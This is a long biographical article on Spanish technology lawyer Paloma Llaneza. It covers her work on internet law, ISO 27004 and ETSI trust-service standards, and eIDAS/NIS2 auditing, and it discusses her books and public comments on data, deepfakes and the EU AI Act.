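# Paloma Llaneza: Spanish technology lawyer, security auditor and author

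## Legal training, law practice and early books on internet law

Paloma Llaneza González is a Spanish lawyer who specialises in technology and information security. She also audits computer systems, edits technical standards and runs a consultancy, Razona LegalTech. She wrote *Datanomics* (2019), a book for general readers about what companies do with personal data.

A technology lawyer advises clients on the law that governs software, data, networks and online business. A systems audit examines whether an organisation's computer systems and the controls around them meet a stated set of requirements. A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out requirements or methods that others can follow and an auditor can check. A statute may require a bank to keep its systems secure without specifying how, in which case a standard supplies the detail and an auditor checks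 whether the bank has met it.

### Training and Razona LegalTech

Little is on public record about her education. Her professional biographies describe her as a lawyer but don't mention her university, graduation year or bar association. When she began, Spain required only a law degree and registration with a bar association to practise (the compulsory entry examination came much later), so she presumably qualified that way.

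Llaneza's practice seems to have begun around 1993. The speaker biographies for the *9th Cybersecurity Standardisation Conference* of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, list her as chief executive of Razona LegalTech from 1993 to the present. She probably supplied that date herself, as speakers usually provide their own biographies. It is consistent with Planeta de Libros' author page, *Paloma Llaneza*, where her publisher credits her with more than twenty-five years of advising businesses on technology, the internet and IT security. However, that page is undated, and its description would fit other starting dates too.

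It is not clear exactly what began in 1993. Lawyers did not use the word "legaltech" then, and the web had hardly any commercial use. Llaneza most likely started her own practice that year and adopted the present name later. The firm's original name is unconfirmed, as is whether it began as a conventional law office.

Razona now sells consultancy. ENISA lists cybersecurity services for banks, financial firms, insurers and "European Central Banks", with critical infrastructure protection and digital identity as specialities. (The plural suggests Europe's national central banks rather than the European Central Bank, but the wording is ambiguous.) The Spanish Science Media Centre's *Paloma Llaneza*, a profile for journalists seeking expert comment, describes Razona more narrowly as a technology consultancy specialising in digital identity. Neither source calls it a law firm, but the work they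 describe is closely tied to legal duties, since banks and operators of critical infrastructure buy security advice partly because regulators require them to be secure.

### Spanish law before the LSSI

Her earliest known book, *Internet y comunicaciones digitales*, came out in Barcelona in about 2000. Spain then had no general statute on online business, so lawyers had to work out how far the nineteenth-century Civil and Commercial Codes, consumer law and a 1999 data protection act applied to it.

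Article 1278 of the Spanish Civil Code makes a contract binding whatever its form, provided that it meets the essential conditions. Article 1261 lists these as the consent of the parties, a definite object and a cause, which is roughly the legal reason for the obligation. None of these conditions requires paper, so a sale agreed by email could be as valid as one agreed in person.

The main difficulty was deciding when a contract was formed, because the two codes had different rules for contracts made by letter. Under the old Civil Code rule, an acceptance bound the person who had made the offer only once that person knew of it. Under the old Commercial Code rule, the contract was complete as soon as the other party replied accepting. Suppose a buyer sends an acceptance on Monday night, and the seller withdraws the offer on Tuesday morning before reading the acceptance. There is a contract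 under the commercial rule but not under the civil rule. This was a known nuisance with letters, but it became a serious problem when sellers received thousands of automatic orders a day and might read none of them.

No law specifically addressed other questions, such as whether a hosting company was liable for illegal material that a customer put on its servers. General rules on fault and criminal responsibility applied, but they were not written for businesses that store other people's pages without reading them.

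The European Union adopted Directive 2000/31/EC on electronic commerce on 8 June 2000, and every member state had to write it into national law. Spain did so with Law 34/2002 of 11 July 2002 on information society services and electronic commerce, known as the LSSI or LSSI-CE. The preamble to the *Ley 34/2002 de servicios de la sociedad de la información* (2002) explains that the law was needed because the internet offered great advantages but legal uncertainties stood in its way, and a suitable legal framework had to clear them up.

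Campillos González (2001), in *La ley de Servicios de la Sociedad de la Información, marco jurídico*, recounts that a first draft of the law existed by March 2000. The law was then delayed, partly by a dispute over freedom of expression. Campillos González was an official in the ministry that drafted the bill, so her article is a good guide to what the drafters intended but not an impartial one on whether the critics had a point. She objected to the popular name "Internet Law". By her account, the bill dealt only with matters that existing law ignored or handled badly, and left the rest of the law in place.

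Its reach was still wide, because an "information society service" meant, broadly, any economic activity carried on electronically at the user's individual request. The term covered online shops, auctions and hosting companies. It also covered search engines and free publications, because a service funded by advertising is an economic activity even if its users pay nothing. It did not cover radio and television broadcasting, since nobody requests a broadcast individually.

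### An online shop and its customer

Take a company in Valencia that sells lamps through its website, and a customer in Seville who wants one.

According to Campillos González, the bill required the company to identify itself before any order. The site had to show, permanently and free of charge, the company's name, address in Spain, registration number, any code of conduct it had joined, and its prices, stated clearly and exactly. The company also had to record its domain name in the public register that listed the company, so that a suspicious customer could check that the website belonged to a real business. A street shop needs none of this because customers can see the premises and know where to go back and complain.

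Before the customer committed to a purchase, the company had to explain the steps that led to a contract and make its general conditions available. The statute as passed was more specific and required the company to say whether it would keep a copy of the contract, how the customer could correct typing mistakes and in which languages the contract could be made.

After the sale, the company had to confirm that it had received the customer's acceptance. It could email an acknowledgement, which the enacted law required within twenty-four hours, or show a confirmation on the site as soon as the customer finished, provided the customer could save it.

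The contract already existed by then. The Civil and Commercial Codes had differed on when consent exists, and the LSSI settled the matter for website sales: where an automatic device handles the contract, consent exists from the moment the customer accepts. A different rule applies to orders sent by email, and here the final law departs from the bill. Under the bill that Campillos González described, consent existed when the seller received the acceptance. Under the Civil Code as amended by the LSSI, it exists when the seller knows of the acceptance or, once the buyer has sent it, could not in good faith be unaware of it. A company therefore gains nothing by leaving its email unread. Both codes now contain the same rule, so it no longer matters whether the lamp is a civil or a commercial purchase.

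The place of the contract was the customer's home in Seville, because the law presumed that consumer contracts were made where the consumer lived and that contracts between businesses were made where the seller was based. Campillos González conceded that this would seldom decide which country's law applied, because the place of contracting was only a residual test in private international law.

The directive rested on the country-of-origin principle, under which a business follows the rules of the member state where it is established and the other states must accept its services. The Valencia company would not have to study Portuguese rules on, say, advertising to serve a customer in Lisbon. Establishment meant a real and lasting place of business, wherever the servers were, so the company could not escape Spanish law by renting a computer in a laxer country. Consumer contracts were a large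 exception. For these, the directive left in force the more protective rules of the Rome Convention of 1980, the treaty that then determined which law governed a contract. This exception would have applied to a shop selling lamps to private buyers abroad.

None of this required an electronic signature. Campillos González called the advanced electronic signature, which ties a document to an identified signer, suitable but not obligatory. The bill also introduced the "trusted third party", an independent firm that archives electronic documents and records their dates. She expected businesses to use such firms for larger transactions. Similar services under later European rules became a large part of Llaneza's work.

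### Hosting companies and commercial email

If the lamps are counterfeit, the shop is liable, as any seller would be. Under the LSSI, the company that hosts the shop's website is an intermediary, and it is not liable for illegal content if its work is purely technical, automatic and passive and it does not know that the content is illegal.

Liability then depends on what counts as knowledge. A host that had to act on every complaint would soon remove lawful pages to be safe. The bill therefore specified that knowledge could come from a competent authority's decision declaring the material illegal, or from other channels such as notice-and-removal procedures agreed between the parties. It applied the same rules to search engines and to sites that link to other people's pages, which the directive had not done. Campillos González pointed to the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998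 as a model.

The bill also gave intermediaries duties towards the state, and these were the duties that worried the critics. If an authority ordered an illegal site to stop and the operator ignored the order, the authority could ask the host, the access provider or the search engine to cut the service, delete the entry or block the page. Campillos González insisted that the bill gave authorities no new power to act. She argued that a regional government that could close an illegal casino could also close a virtual one run from its territory. But a few lines later she called the power over intermediaries a "new faculty" and said that authorities *should* use it only after failing with the operator itself. Her first claim therefore holds only for site operators. The objection about free expression was strongest for intermediaries, since a company with no stake in a page has little reason to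 defend it.

The law required businesses to get the recipient's consent before sending commercial email, a model known as opt-in, and to label the message as advertising. Campillos González gave two reasons for requiring consent. First, advertisers pay to deliver leaflets, but recipients and their access providers bear most of the cost of bulk email, and the sender's profit rises with every address added. Second, an email address is personal data, and the data protection act of 1999 already required consent, as a general rule, before anyone collected it.

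This meant the shop in Valencia could not simply write to last month's customers about this month's lamps. The European proposal on privacy in electronic communications, then under negotiation, had an exception for existing customers, and Campillos González noted that the Spanish bill had none. Parliament added one in 2003, so a business that had rewritten its mailing practice for the new law had to review it again within about a year.

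### The early books

*Internet y comunicaciones digitales* predates the LSSI. In about 2000 an author could describe the codes, the data protection act and the new directive, but could only guess at what the Spanish statute would contain. Some years after the LSSI had made part of the book out of date, at least one academic lawyer, writing on constitutional law and information technology, still recommended it on the convergence of computing and telecommunications, together with Pablo García Mexía's *Principios de Derecho de Internet* (2005).

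Two further titles follow the law closely. *Aplicación práctica de la LSSI-CE*, from about 2003, is presented as a practical guide to applying the statute. There was plainly a market for one, since the LSSI covered almost every business with a website, many of which had no lawyer who knew the field, and fines for the most serious breaches reached 600,000 euros. *e-contratos*, from about 2004, covers online contracts, where the LSSI had made drafting matter most because a seller cannot correct the terms after a click has formed the contract. Both titles suggest that the books were meant for businesses and their advisers more than for academics. No reviews of either have been found.

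The LSSI's rules on contracts have aged better than much of the rest of the law. A chapter on blockchain in *Ellas. Retos, amenazas y oportunidades en un mundo conectado* (2019), a collective volume written entirely by women and coordinated by Llaneza, applies them to "smart contracts", programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically. It starts from article 23, which gives electronic contracts full effect if consent and the other requirements are present. Where the law requires a written document, an electronic one is enough, and the parties need not agree beforehand to use electronic means. Family and inheritance contracts are excluded, and contracts that need a notary or a court remain subject to their own rules. The chapter concludes that a smart contract is only software that follows instructions, and becomes a legal contract only if someone can prove consent, object and cause,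 the three elements the Civil Code has always required.

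## Security auditing and work on technical standards

From 2004 to 2011 Llaneza convened the Spanish working group on the ISO 27000 family, the international standards for managing information security. The dates come from her ENISA biography, also the only known source for several of her later roles. AENOR, then Spain's standards body, ran the group as the national "mirror" of an international one. The Spanish group discussed each draft, decided Spain's comments and vote, and instructed the delegates to the international meetings.

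The Ministerio de Administraciones Públicas (2007) wrote in *Normalización en seguridad de las tecnologías de la información* that Spain had no IT security standards of its own before 2001. By 2004 there were five documents, four of them equivalents of international texts. The Spanish committee to which the group belonged had begun working internationally earlier. In 1998 it proposed what became an international standard on time stamping, the first ISO standard to come from one of its proposals. In May 2006 Madrid hosted the international subcommittee for the second time.

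### Qualifications as an auditor

ENISA lists Llaneza as an ISO 27001 lead auditor and a Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) "since 2005". A lead auditor has trained to plan audits and direct the audit team. The CISA is a broader qualification in auditing computer systems. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, awards it to people who pass an exam and have several years of relevant experience.

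The 2005 date may apply to only one of the two qualifications. ISO/IEC 27001 came out on 14 October 2005, so Llaneza would have had to qualify under it within weeks. She may have first qualified under its British predecessor, or 2005 may be the year of her CISA.

### ISO/IEC 27004 and the editor's job

ENISA also lists her as editor of ISO/IEC 27004, the standard on measuring whether information security management works. The editor of an ISO standard keeps the draft, collects comments from national bodies, proposes an answer to each, and rewrites the text once the working group has decided what goes into it.

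The international subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, appoints editors project by project. In its *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024), for example, it approved a new revision of 27004 under a British editor, David Brewer, with co-editors from Sweden and India. The first working draft was due in December 2024, a committee draft in December 2025, a draft international standard in December 2026 and publication in December 2027. Llaneza's biography also calls her "Leading Editor" for the whole 27000 family. That title doesn't match how the subcommittee appoints editors now, and it may refer mainly to her work on 27004.

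Llaneza's biography doesn't specify which edition of the standard she co-edited, but it was most likely the first, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security management — Measurement* (2009), dated 15 December 2009. Spain proposed the standard in autumn 2004, the year Llaneza became convenor. In 2007 the Ministerio de Administraciones Públicas reported that the draft had taken in nearly all of Spain's contribution and had a Spanish *coeditora* (the feminine form of "co-editor"), whom it did not name. Llaneza may instead have co-edited the second edition, which the IEC (2016) dates to 15 December 2016, but her term as convenor ended five years before it appeared.

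ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to identify the risks to its information, choose controls against them, check whether the controls work and correct those that don't. A company can hire a certification body to audit it against these requirements. The company must also measure its security, but 27001 doesn't specify what to measure or how, so ISO/IEC 27004 provides a method. Interoperable Europe's *ISO/IEC 27004:2016*, an entry in a European Commission catalogue, describes the standard's subject as what the profession commonly calls "security metrics". Companies cannot be certified against 27004 because it is guidance.

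In a hypothetical company, managers must review every user account each quarter, so that people who have left or changed jobs lose access they no longer need. They reviewed 460 of the 500 accounts on time. The first edition of 27004 called counts like these "base measures" and the percentage calculated from them, here 92%, a "derived measure". The company's target was 95%, or 475 accounts, so it fell 15 accounts short.

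The figure is useful only if somebody acts on it. If 30 of the 40 late reviews were in one department that had no manager that quarter, the company knows what to fix. An auditor working to 27001 would want to see that the company had measured, noticed the shortfall and responded, and the company would not necessarily lose its certificate for missing the target. The percentage doesn't measure how carefully managers review accounts, so a manager who approved 100 in ten minutes without reading any of them would still count as on time.

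### From the accreditation body to the supervisor

Since 2016 Llaneza has worked on more specialised audits. ENISA describes her as eIDAS and eID scheme manager at CerteIDAS, part of the Certicar group, with responsibility for the technical management of its schemes. eIDAS is the 2014 EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Trust services support electronic transactions, for instance by issuing the certificates behind electronic signatures, seals or time stamps. A certification scheme is the set of rules and procedures for auditing one kind of product or service, so a scheme manager is responsible for the method and need not take part in every audit.

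The chain of checks has four links, as the example of Ivnosys Soluciones, a Valencian company, shows. Ivnosys is a trust service provider that issues certificates for electronic seals. A seal works roughly like a person's signature, showing which organisation issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. If the seal is "qualified", courts throughout the EU presume both things unless someone proves otherwise. Ivnosys needs an independent audit to offer qualified seals.

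The auditor must be accredited by a member state's accreditation body, which in Spain is ENAC. ENAC's *Anexo Técnico Nº 04/C-PR336* (2025) dates Certicar's accreditation to 23 February 2018, about two years after Llaneza's post began. The eIDAS rules on trust services had applied only since July 2016, so she presumably spent part of that time building the scheme that ENAC then assessed. The accreditation covers four qualified services: certificates for signatures, certificates for seals, time stamps and registered electronic delivery. ENAC last revised this scope in March 2025, a month before Certicar certified Ivnosys.

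Certicar is the conformity assessment body, the accredited auditor. Spain's supervisor, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, explains what such a body must do in its *Guía de notificación de servicios electrónicos de confianza cualificados*. The auditor first reviews the provider's documents, then visits the provider's premises, and those of any firm that handles outsourced parts of the service, to check that practice matches the documents. If it finds a fault, the provider must draw up a dated plan to correct it, and the auditor must approve the plan and check the result.

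Ivnosys received Certicar's certificate *Servicio de emisión de certificados electrónicos cualificados para sellos electrónicos*, which is valid from 24 April 2025 to 24 April 2027. It covers seals for companies and public bodies, and the seal that Ivnosys uses for its own time-stamping service. Ivnosys created its root certificate, on which all the others depend, in September 2020, so the Certicar certificate was probably a renewal.

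Certicar's chief executive, Cristina Ortiz Barberán, signed the certificate. It does not name the auditors, and nothing connects Llaneza with this audit beyond her post at the firm. The signature isn't evidence of who did the audit, because under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard to which ENAC accredits Certicar, whoever decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation.

The supervisor, in Spain the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, receives the report and can ask for more information or reach the opposite conclusion, even if the report is favourable. A new provider may begin only when its service appears on the official trusted list. After that it must send a new report at least every 24 months, which is why the Ivnosys certificate lasts two years. It must also give a month's notice of any change to the service and three months' notice of closing it. The ministry adds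 that the report must establish compliance with the law. Meeting a technical standard is evidence of this, but is not enough in itself.

### Technical books on identity and connected devices

These checks are worth little if a provider issues a certificate to an impostor. Llaneza's technical book *Identidad digital* (2021) focuses on this problem, examining how a company can establish who its customer is. She argues that nobody can safely attribute an online act to a person unless someone has first linked that person's legal identity to the digital one. Doing this face to face was already awkward for a business that did everything else online, and the Covid lockdowns made it impossible for a time. In May 2021 a Spanish ministerial order set rules for identifying applicants remotely, and the book includes a full commentary on it.

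Llaneza spends several pages on the question "what is identity?", though she tells readers they may skip it. She finds most answers from philosophy and the social sciences unsuitable for legal use. For example, a person with advanced Alzheimer's disease may seem to be someone else but is legally the same person. She prefers the cryptographer Jorge Dávila's definition of identity as a set of data linked to one another and to a single identifier. According to the synopsis of *Identidad digital*, she was responsible for drafting the right to digital identity in the working group on Spain's charter of digital rights.

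She returned to the subject after the EU revised eIDAS, in *La identidad digital* (Llaneza, 2025), which describes digital identity as a modular system in which people combine different verified attributes to suit each transaction. The revising regulation, *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1183* (2024), requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet that supports this. Holders should be able to prove a fact without disclosing the data behind it, for example that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

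Her other technical book of these years, *Seguridad y responsabilidad en la Internet de las cosas (IoT)* (2018), is about who is liable when a connected device causes harm. She had already coordinated a privacy group for *Estado del arte e implicaciones de seguridad y privacidad*, a study by ISMS Forum, a Spanish association of security professionals. The 2018 book's cover text opens with an accident only weeks before publication, when a self-driving Uber car on test killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver wasn't paying attention, but the car's sensors also failed to detect the woman. An inquiry into an accident with an ordinary car would begin with the driver, but here the makers of the car and its sensors, the software developer and the company running the test might all share the blame.

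Llaneza found little European security law that dealt with connected devices in detail. The 2016 NIS Directive required operators of essential services, including transport, to manage risks to their networks, but she considered it far too general to apply to connected devices or to the operators of "intelligent" public transport.

### The 2022 talk in Berlin

NIS2, the directive that replaced it, covers Llaneza's own field because it applies to trust service providers of any size. She discussed the consequences at CA Day, a meeting in Berlin, on 27 October 2022. Her slides, *NIS2 and eIDAS2* (2022), are subtitled "How to audit Trust Services in 2025". The EU had not yet adopted NIS2 or the revision of eIDAS, and she called the eIDAS revision a "moving target".

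The difficulty came from dividing one provider's security duties between two laws. eIDAS is a regulation and applies directly in every member state, but NIS2 is a directive, which each state implements through its own legislation. The draft revision of eIDAS nevertheless required the provider's audit, held every 24 months, to cover both.

Llaneza expected two audits with partly overlapping scopes unless Europe agreed on common requirements. A provider needs backups under both laws, for example, but only eIDAS covers checking an applicant's identity before issuing a certificate. An auditor with two separate lists of requirements might examine the same backups twice against different criteria.

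ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, raised a related worry four months later in *NIS2 and its impact on eIDAS standards* (2023). A qualified provider had needed only one assessment, in one member state, to sell its services throughout the EU, but divergent national versions of NIS2 might require more. ETSI acknowledged that a provider answers to the state where it is established, but thought problems could still arise if another state required companies under NIS2 to buy only from suppliers that met that state's version of the rules.

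Llaneza also warned that trust service providers could face double supervision under the draft of NIS2. A recital encouraged states to give the new supervisory role to the bodies that already supervised these providers under eIDAS, but recitals only explain a law and aren't binding. In a state that ignored it, two authorities would supervise the same provider, which would have to report the same incident at least twice, not counting any report due under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

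The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022 and the revised eIDAS in April 2024. The result for audits is better than she had warned. The two scopes remain, because the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital requires each report to confirm compliance with both eIDAS and Article 21 of NIS2, which lists the security measures, but one auditor can cover both in one report. The European Commission also reduced the risk of 27 different lists by adopting a regulation in October 2024 that details what NIS2 requires of trust service providers across the EU.

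Implementing rules for eIDAS followed in 2025. Regulation 2025/1572 governs how a provider notifies the supervisor, 2025/2162 sets the minimum contents of the audit report, and 2025/2530 lists the standards for qualified providers. The ministry still recommends Spanish security guides alongside ENISA's, but generally as good practice. Llaneza's warning about audits depended on the absence of common European requirements, which the EU has largely remedied.

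The final directive kept the recital as a recommendation, so supervision still depends on each government. Where the two roles are separate, the eIDAS supervisor has to ask the NIS2 authority to check the provider's security. The draft that Llaneza showed in Berlin required the NIS2 authority to report within three days of finishing the check, but set no limit on how long the check could take. By February 2023 ETSI was quoting a version that gave the authority two months from the request, or longer if it explained the delay. Spain's law to implement NIS2 was still a draft in April 2025, six months after the EU's deadline.

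Her prediction about incident reports has held up best. Under the revised eIDAS, a qualified provider must notify its supervisor of a serious breach within 24 hours. Under NIS2, it must also notify the national incident response team or the competent authority, within 24 hours if the incident affects its trust services. If personal data leaked, the GDPR normally allows 72 hours to inform the data protection authority. In November 2025 the Commission in effect acknowledged this duplication by proposing a single entry point for filing such notices.

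### Editing ETSI EN 319 401

ETSI EN 319 401 already gave auditors a standard for the common requirements that Llaneza wanted. It sets the general policy and security requirements for all trust service providers, and ETSI's standards for particular services, such as issuing certificates or time stamps, build on it. ENISA lists Llaneza as the editor of EN 319 401 and says the work incorporates the cybersecurity controls of NIS2.

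In 2023 ETSI compared the standard with NIS2 line by line. The standard fully covered security policy, staff training and cryptography. It included access control principles, such as giving users only the access their jobs require, but didn't cover multi-factor authentication, such as requiring a code from a phone as well as a password. It also had a gap in supply chain security, where NIS2 requires providers to take their direct suppliers into account. For example, a provider that rents space in a data centre depends on the landlord's locks and staff.

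The passage on access control contains the words "In my opinion", which are odd in a committee document and may mean that one person drafted it. That person could be Llaneza, since her Berlin slides included a mapping of the same two texts, but ETSI's reports don't list their drafters.

The gaps led to what ETSI (2024) called a "major revision for NIS2", with new requirements on supply chains. National standards bodies voted on it until 31 May 2024, and ETSI hoped the EU would recognise it as the way to apply NIS2 to trust services. OVE's *General Policy Requirements for Trust Service Providers* (2026), the Austrian edition of a later version, 3.2.1, dates ETSI's publication of that version to January 2026. ENISA described Llaneza as editor in 2025, between the two revisions, so she almost certainly worked on version 3.2.1. It is not confirmed whether she also edited the 2024 revision.

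New requirements take time to reach audits. In April 2025 Certicar assessed Ivnosys against version 2.3.1, which predates the NIS2 revision. The legal provisions listed on the certificate include Article 19 of eIDAS, which NIS2 repealed from October 2024, but none from NIS2. The registration number ends in 24, so the work may have begun in 2024 under the older texts.

Llaneza edits a standard that her own firm audits against. This helps in practice because an auditor knows which requirements an outsider can verify and which are too vague to check. It also gives an audit firm some influence over the rules it is paid to apply, although the national vote prevents any editor from settling the text alone.

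Llaneza sat on a panel about providers' views of the revised eIDAS at ENISA's 2023 forum on trust services. For a session on how Europe's cybersecurity laws interact, at its 2025 standardisation conference, ENISA listed her under both Certicar and ETSI's trust services committee. In Spain, she coordinates the eIDAS group at the National Cybersecurity Forum, where public bodies, companies and academics work together on cybersecurity policy. The only known source for that role is her ENISA biography, which does not give a starting date or describe what the group has produced.

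## Datanomics and her public comments on data and AI

Deusto published Llaneza's *Datanomics* on 19 February 2019, almost nine months after the GDPR began to apply. The regulation, still in force in December 2026, lets a company use personal data only on a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. In 2018 companies responded to it by emailing people large numbers of new privacy policies, and Deusto addresses the book to someone who has spent months accepting them unread. Llaneza is not known to have explained in an interview why she wrote it.

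One blurb for Llaneza's book distinguishes four kinds of data: what people give voluntarily, what they generate in daily life, what they leave behind without knowing it, and what companies infer from the other three. Inferred data is the hardest to control because people never provide it themselves.

The fullest published account of the argument is Héctor Fouce's review *Llaneza, Paloma (2019), Datanomics* (2019), in a journal of communication studies. Programmers once designed systems to produce only the data a task needed, because computing power was scarce. Once processing became cheap, companies could keep everything and look for patterns in it later. Google and Facebook used the resulting predictions to gain their hold on online advertising, and police forces and financial forecasters now use similar models. Users help train these models every time they fill in a questionnaire or identify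 an image. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets.

### A vacuum cleaner, a bracelet and a phone

In its blurb for the book, the publisher asks whether a Roomba is more dangerous than an unlocked car, what an Instagram account has in common with a fitness bracelet, why a bank might refuse a loan to someone who has never defaulted, and why people who feel intimidated when the police ask for their papers ignore the location trail their phone leaves. The blurb gives no answers, but the practices behind the questions are well known.

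A robot vacuum cleaner maps a home to clean it. The map shows how big the home is, and the cleaning schedule suggests when nobody is in. Vitrià, a professor of computing in Barcelona, asks whether such robots collect sensitive data that somebody could sell. The manufacturer is the first to use the data, but others may later obtain whatever it has collected. In 2017 the head of iRobot, which makes the Roomba, talked of sharing maps with other technology companies if customers agreed. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan for its Chinese supplier to take it over.

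A fitness bracelet records pulse, movement and sleep, which its maker can use to estimate fitness, stress or the onset of an illness. Some insurers offer discounts to customers who share these readings. An Instagram account shows where the same person eats and with whom. Presumably the connection is that a company can combine both kinds of data into one profile. The GDPR gives health data extra protection and usually requires explicit consent to use it.

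A phone calculates its position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. Its overnight location is probably its owner's home, and a weekly stop at a clinic or a mosque suggests an illness or a religion. Some app developers sell these location histories to data brokers, who sell them on to advertisers and, in some countries, to government agencies. Removing the owner's name does little to hide their identity, because few people share both a home address and a workplace. A police officer who checks an identity card learns where one person is at one moment, while a phone's location history may cover years.

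### The refused loan

Suppose a woman who has never missed a payment asks a bank for a loan of 6,000 euros. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, which holds her past addresses, current loans and any unpaid debts. The agency compares her with earlier borrowers who also had a short credit history and a recent change of address. Of every 1,000 such borrowers, 80 failed to repay.

If the bank earns 400 euros on each loan that is repaid and loses 5,000 on each default, then out of 1,000 loans to this group, it earns 368,000 euros on the 920 that are repaid and loses 400,000 on the 80 that are not. The bank does better to refuse all 1,000 applicants, including those who would have repaid. Her clean record is weak evidence that she will repay, because someone who has hardly borrowed has had few chances to default.

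Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone and that seriously affect someone. A lender may take them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. For years, credit agencies could argue that they only calculated a score and that the bank took the decision. On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice rejected this defence and ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

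Two days later, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), Llaneza said the ruling declared the German scoring system unlawful. The judgment did not go that far. The court had serious doubts about the German statute that might authorise such scoring, but left the question to a German court.

The woman can now ask for a person to review an automated refusal, give her side and contest the result. Since a second ruling, in February 2025, she can also demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data. The lender might explain, for example, that two more years at the same address would have changed the outcome, but giving her only a formula is not enough. Under a new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders may not use data from social networks to assess her. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence,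 also classes credit scoring as high-risk and adds duties on data quality and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

She still has no right to the loan. An employee who reviews her file may look at the same 8% default rate and refuse her again.

### Consent and competition

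The publisher repeats the familiar line that if a product is free, you are probably the product. In Fouce's account, people give up data in exchange, but they misjudge how much they are giving up because they think of privacy as what they choose to post. This is a serious problem for consent, which the GDPR requires to be informed. A company can offer the information but cannot make anyone read it, and even a careful reader will struggle to judge what the company may later infer.

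Fouce's review is favourable, and no hostile one is known. Llaneza's argument, as he reports it, is weakest on competition law. In his account, she argues that antitrust rules treat a company's dominance as a problem only when it affects consumer prices, and so overlook free services. This was a fair criticism of much American practice, but European authorities had already gone further. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in its search results, which are free. On 7 February 2019, twelve days before the book came out, the German competition authority announced an order against Facebook for combining users' data from different sources without their voluntary consent. It treated the data collection itself as an abuse of dominance. Llaneza is not known to have replied to this objection.

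Fouce reports Llaneza's diagnosis in more detail than her remedies. He himself concludes that the companies should answer for what they do and redistribute some of what they earn. Llaneza's proposals are clearer in her later comments on particular laws.

### Synthetic pornography

Her article "Victims of artificial intelligence" probably dates from 2023, because Science Media Centre lists it below a December 2023 piece on a page that seems to run newest to oldest. According to its summary, no criminal offence covers synthetic pornography, and the authorities lack the staff and equipment to examine victims' and perpetrators' phones quickly. The summary suggests that the law could restrict the tools to professional settings, known developers and lawful purposes.

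The claim about criminal law was too broad. Spain already punished realistic sexual images of minors, and in 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz convicted fifteen minors over AI-made nudes of girls in the town of Almendralejo. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has warned that "undressing" people with AI can already be a crime or bring a fine, according to press headlines in a file it published. Another headline there reports a 2,000-euro fine for the parents of a minor who made such an image of a classmate.

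The claim is stronger for adult victims, since prosecutors had to rely on general offences such as those against moral integrity. In *Inteligencia artificial, deepfakes y violencia de género*, Lloria García asks whether criminal law's existing categories can protect people from misuse of AI without weakening legal guarantees. A government bill proposed adding article 173 bis to the Penal Code to deal with the problem.

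The EU has since moved towards controlling the tools. The Spanish government announced in *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los 'deepfakes'* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) that negotiators had agreed on 7 May to ban the marketing and use of AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. The ban is narrower than the proposal in Llaneza's article, which would restrict who may develop such tools and so could affect every image generator. Her proposal would also be harder to enforce, because anyone can download an open image model and alter it at home, where a rule about known developers would have little effect.

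### The AI Act

When EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act in December 2023, Llaneza expected its main effect on business to be limits on automated decisions that use personal data, including profiles of behaviour or emotion. She doubted that Europe could enforce it against foreign companies. She told Science Media Centre Spain that they would treat possible fines as an operating risk and decide which ones were worth paying. She wanted Europe to encourage competitive tools of its own that met its rules, and said that until then it would be "a colony of the US".

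The maximum fine for prohibited practices, 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, is too large to dismiss as a running cost. For Meta, 7% of 2025 advertising revenue alone would be almost 14 billion dollars. But regulators seldom impose fines near the maximum. The largest GDPR fine up to then, 1.2 billion euros against Meta in 2023, was little more than a quarter of what the law allowed, which supports her point.

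She was wrong to say that the act had not addressed the risks of foundation models, the large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT. According to Ecija (2023), a Spanish law firm, the deal imposed transparency duties on these models before they reached the market, and stricter rules on the most powerful. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, by contrast, thought the duties so heavy that the large companies' current systems could not operate in Europe, but three years later they still operate there. Llaneza may have meant that the duties were too weak, since she also complained that the act neglected generative AI for consumers.

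Her remark about standards, the field she works in, has held up better. She said that no regulation now works without technical standards and implementing rules, and that "the devil" is in those details. The European standards for high-risk AI were late, which the Commission gave as a reason for postponing the duties.

The act has been in force since August 2024, and its first bans and its rules for general-purpose models already apply. On 26 May 2026 the Spanish cabinet sent Congress a bill to adapt national law to the act. The bill would create an inventory of AI systems used in the state's administrative procedures, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). Amendments were due by 30 June, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), and no final vote is known.

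### Spain's planned ban for under-16s

On 3 February 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced that Spain would ban under-16s from social media and hold platforms' executives responsible for violations. Llaneza's comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *Pedro Sánchez announces that Spain will ban children under 16 from accessing* (2026) mostly concerned how to check users' ages without creating a new privacy problem.

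Bluesky had recently asked her to prove her age by credit card, face scan or identity card before she could open a direct message, and she disliked all three options. A child can take a parent's credit card, and using one means trusting a company whose security is unknown. A face scan leaves measurements that a system can use to recognise the person again, even if nobody keeps the photograph. The AEPD already considers copying an identity card excessive, and a larger company might one day buy Bluesky and acquire the copies.

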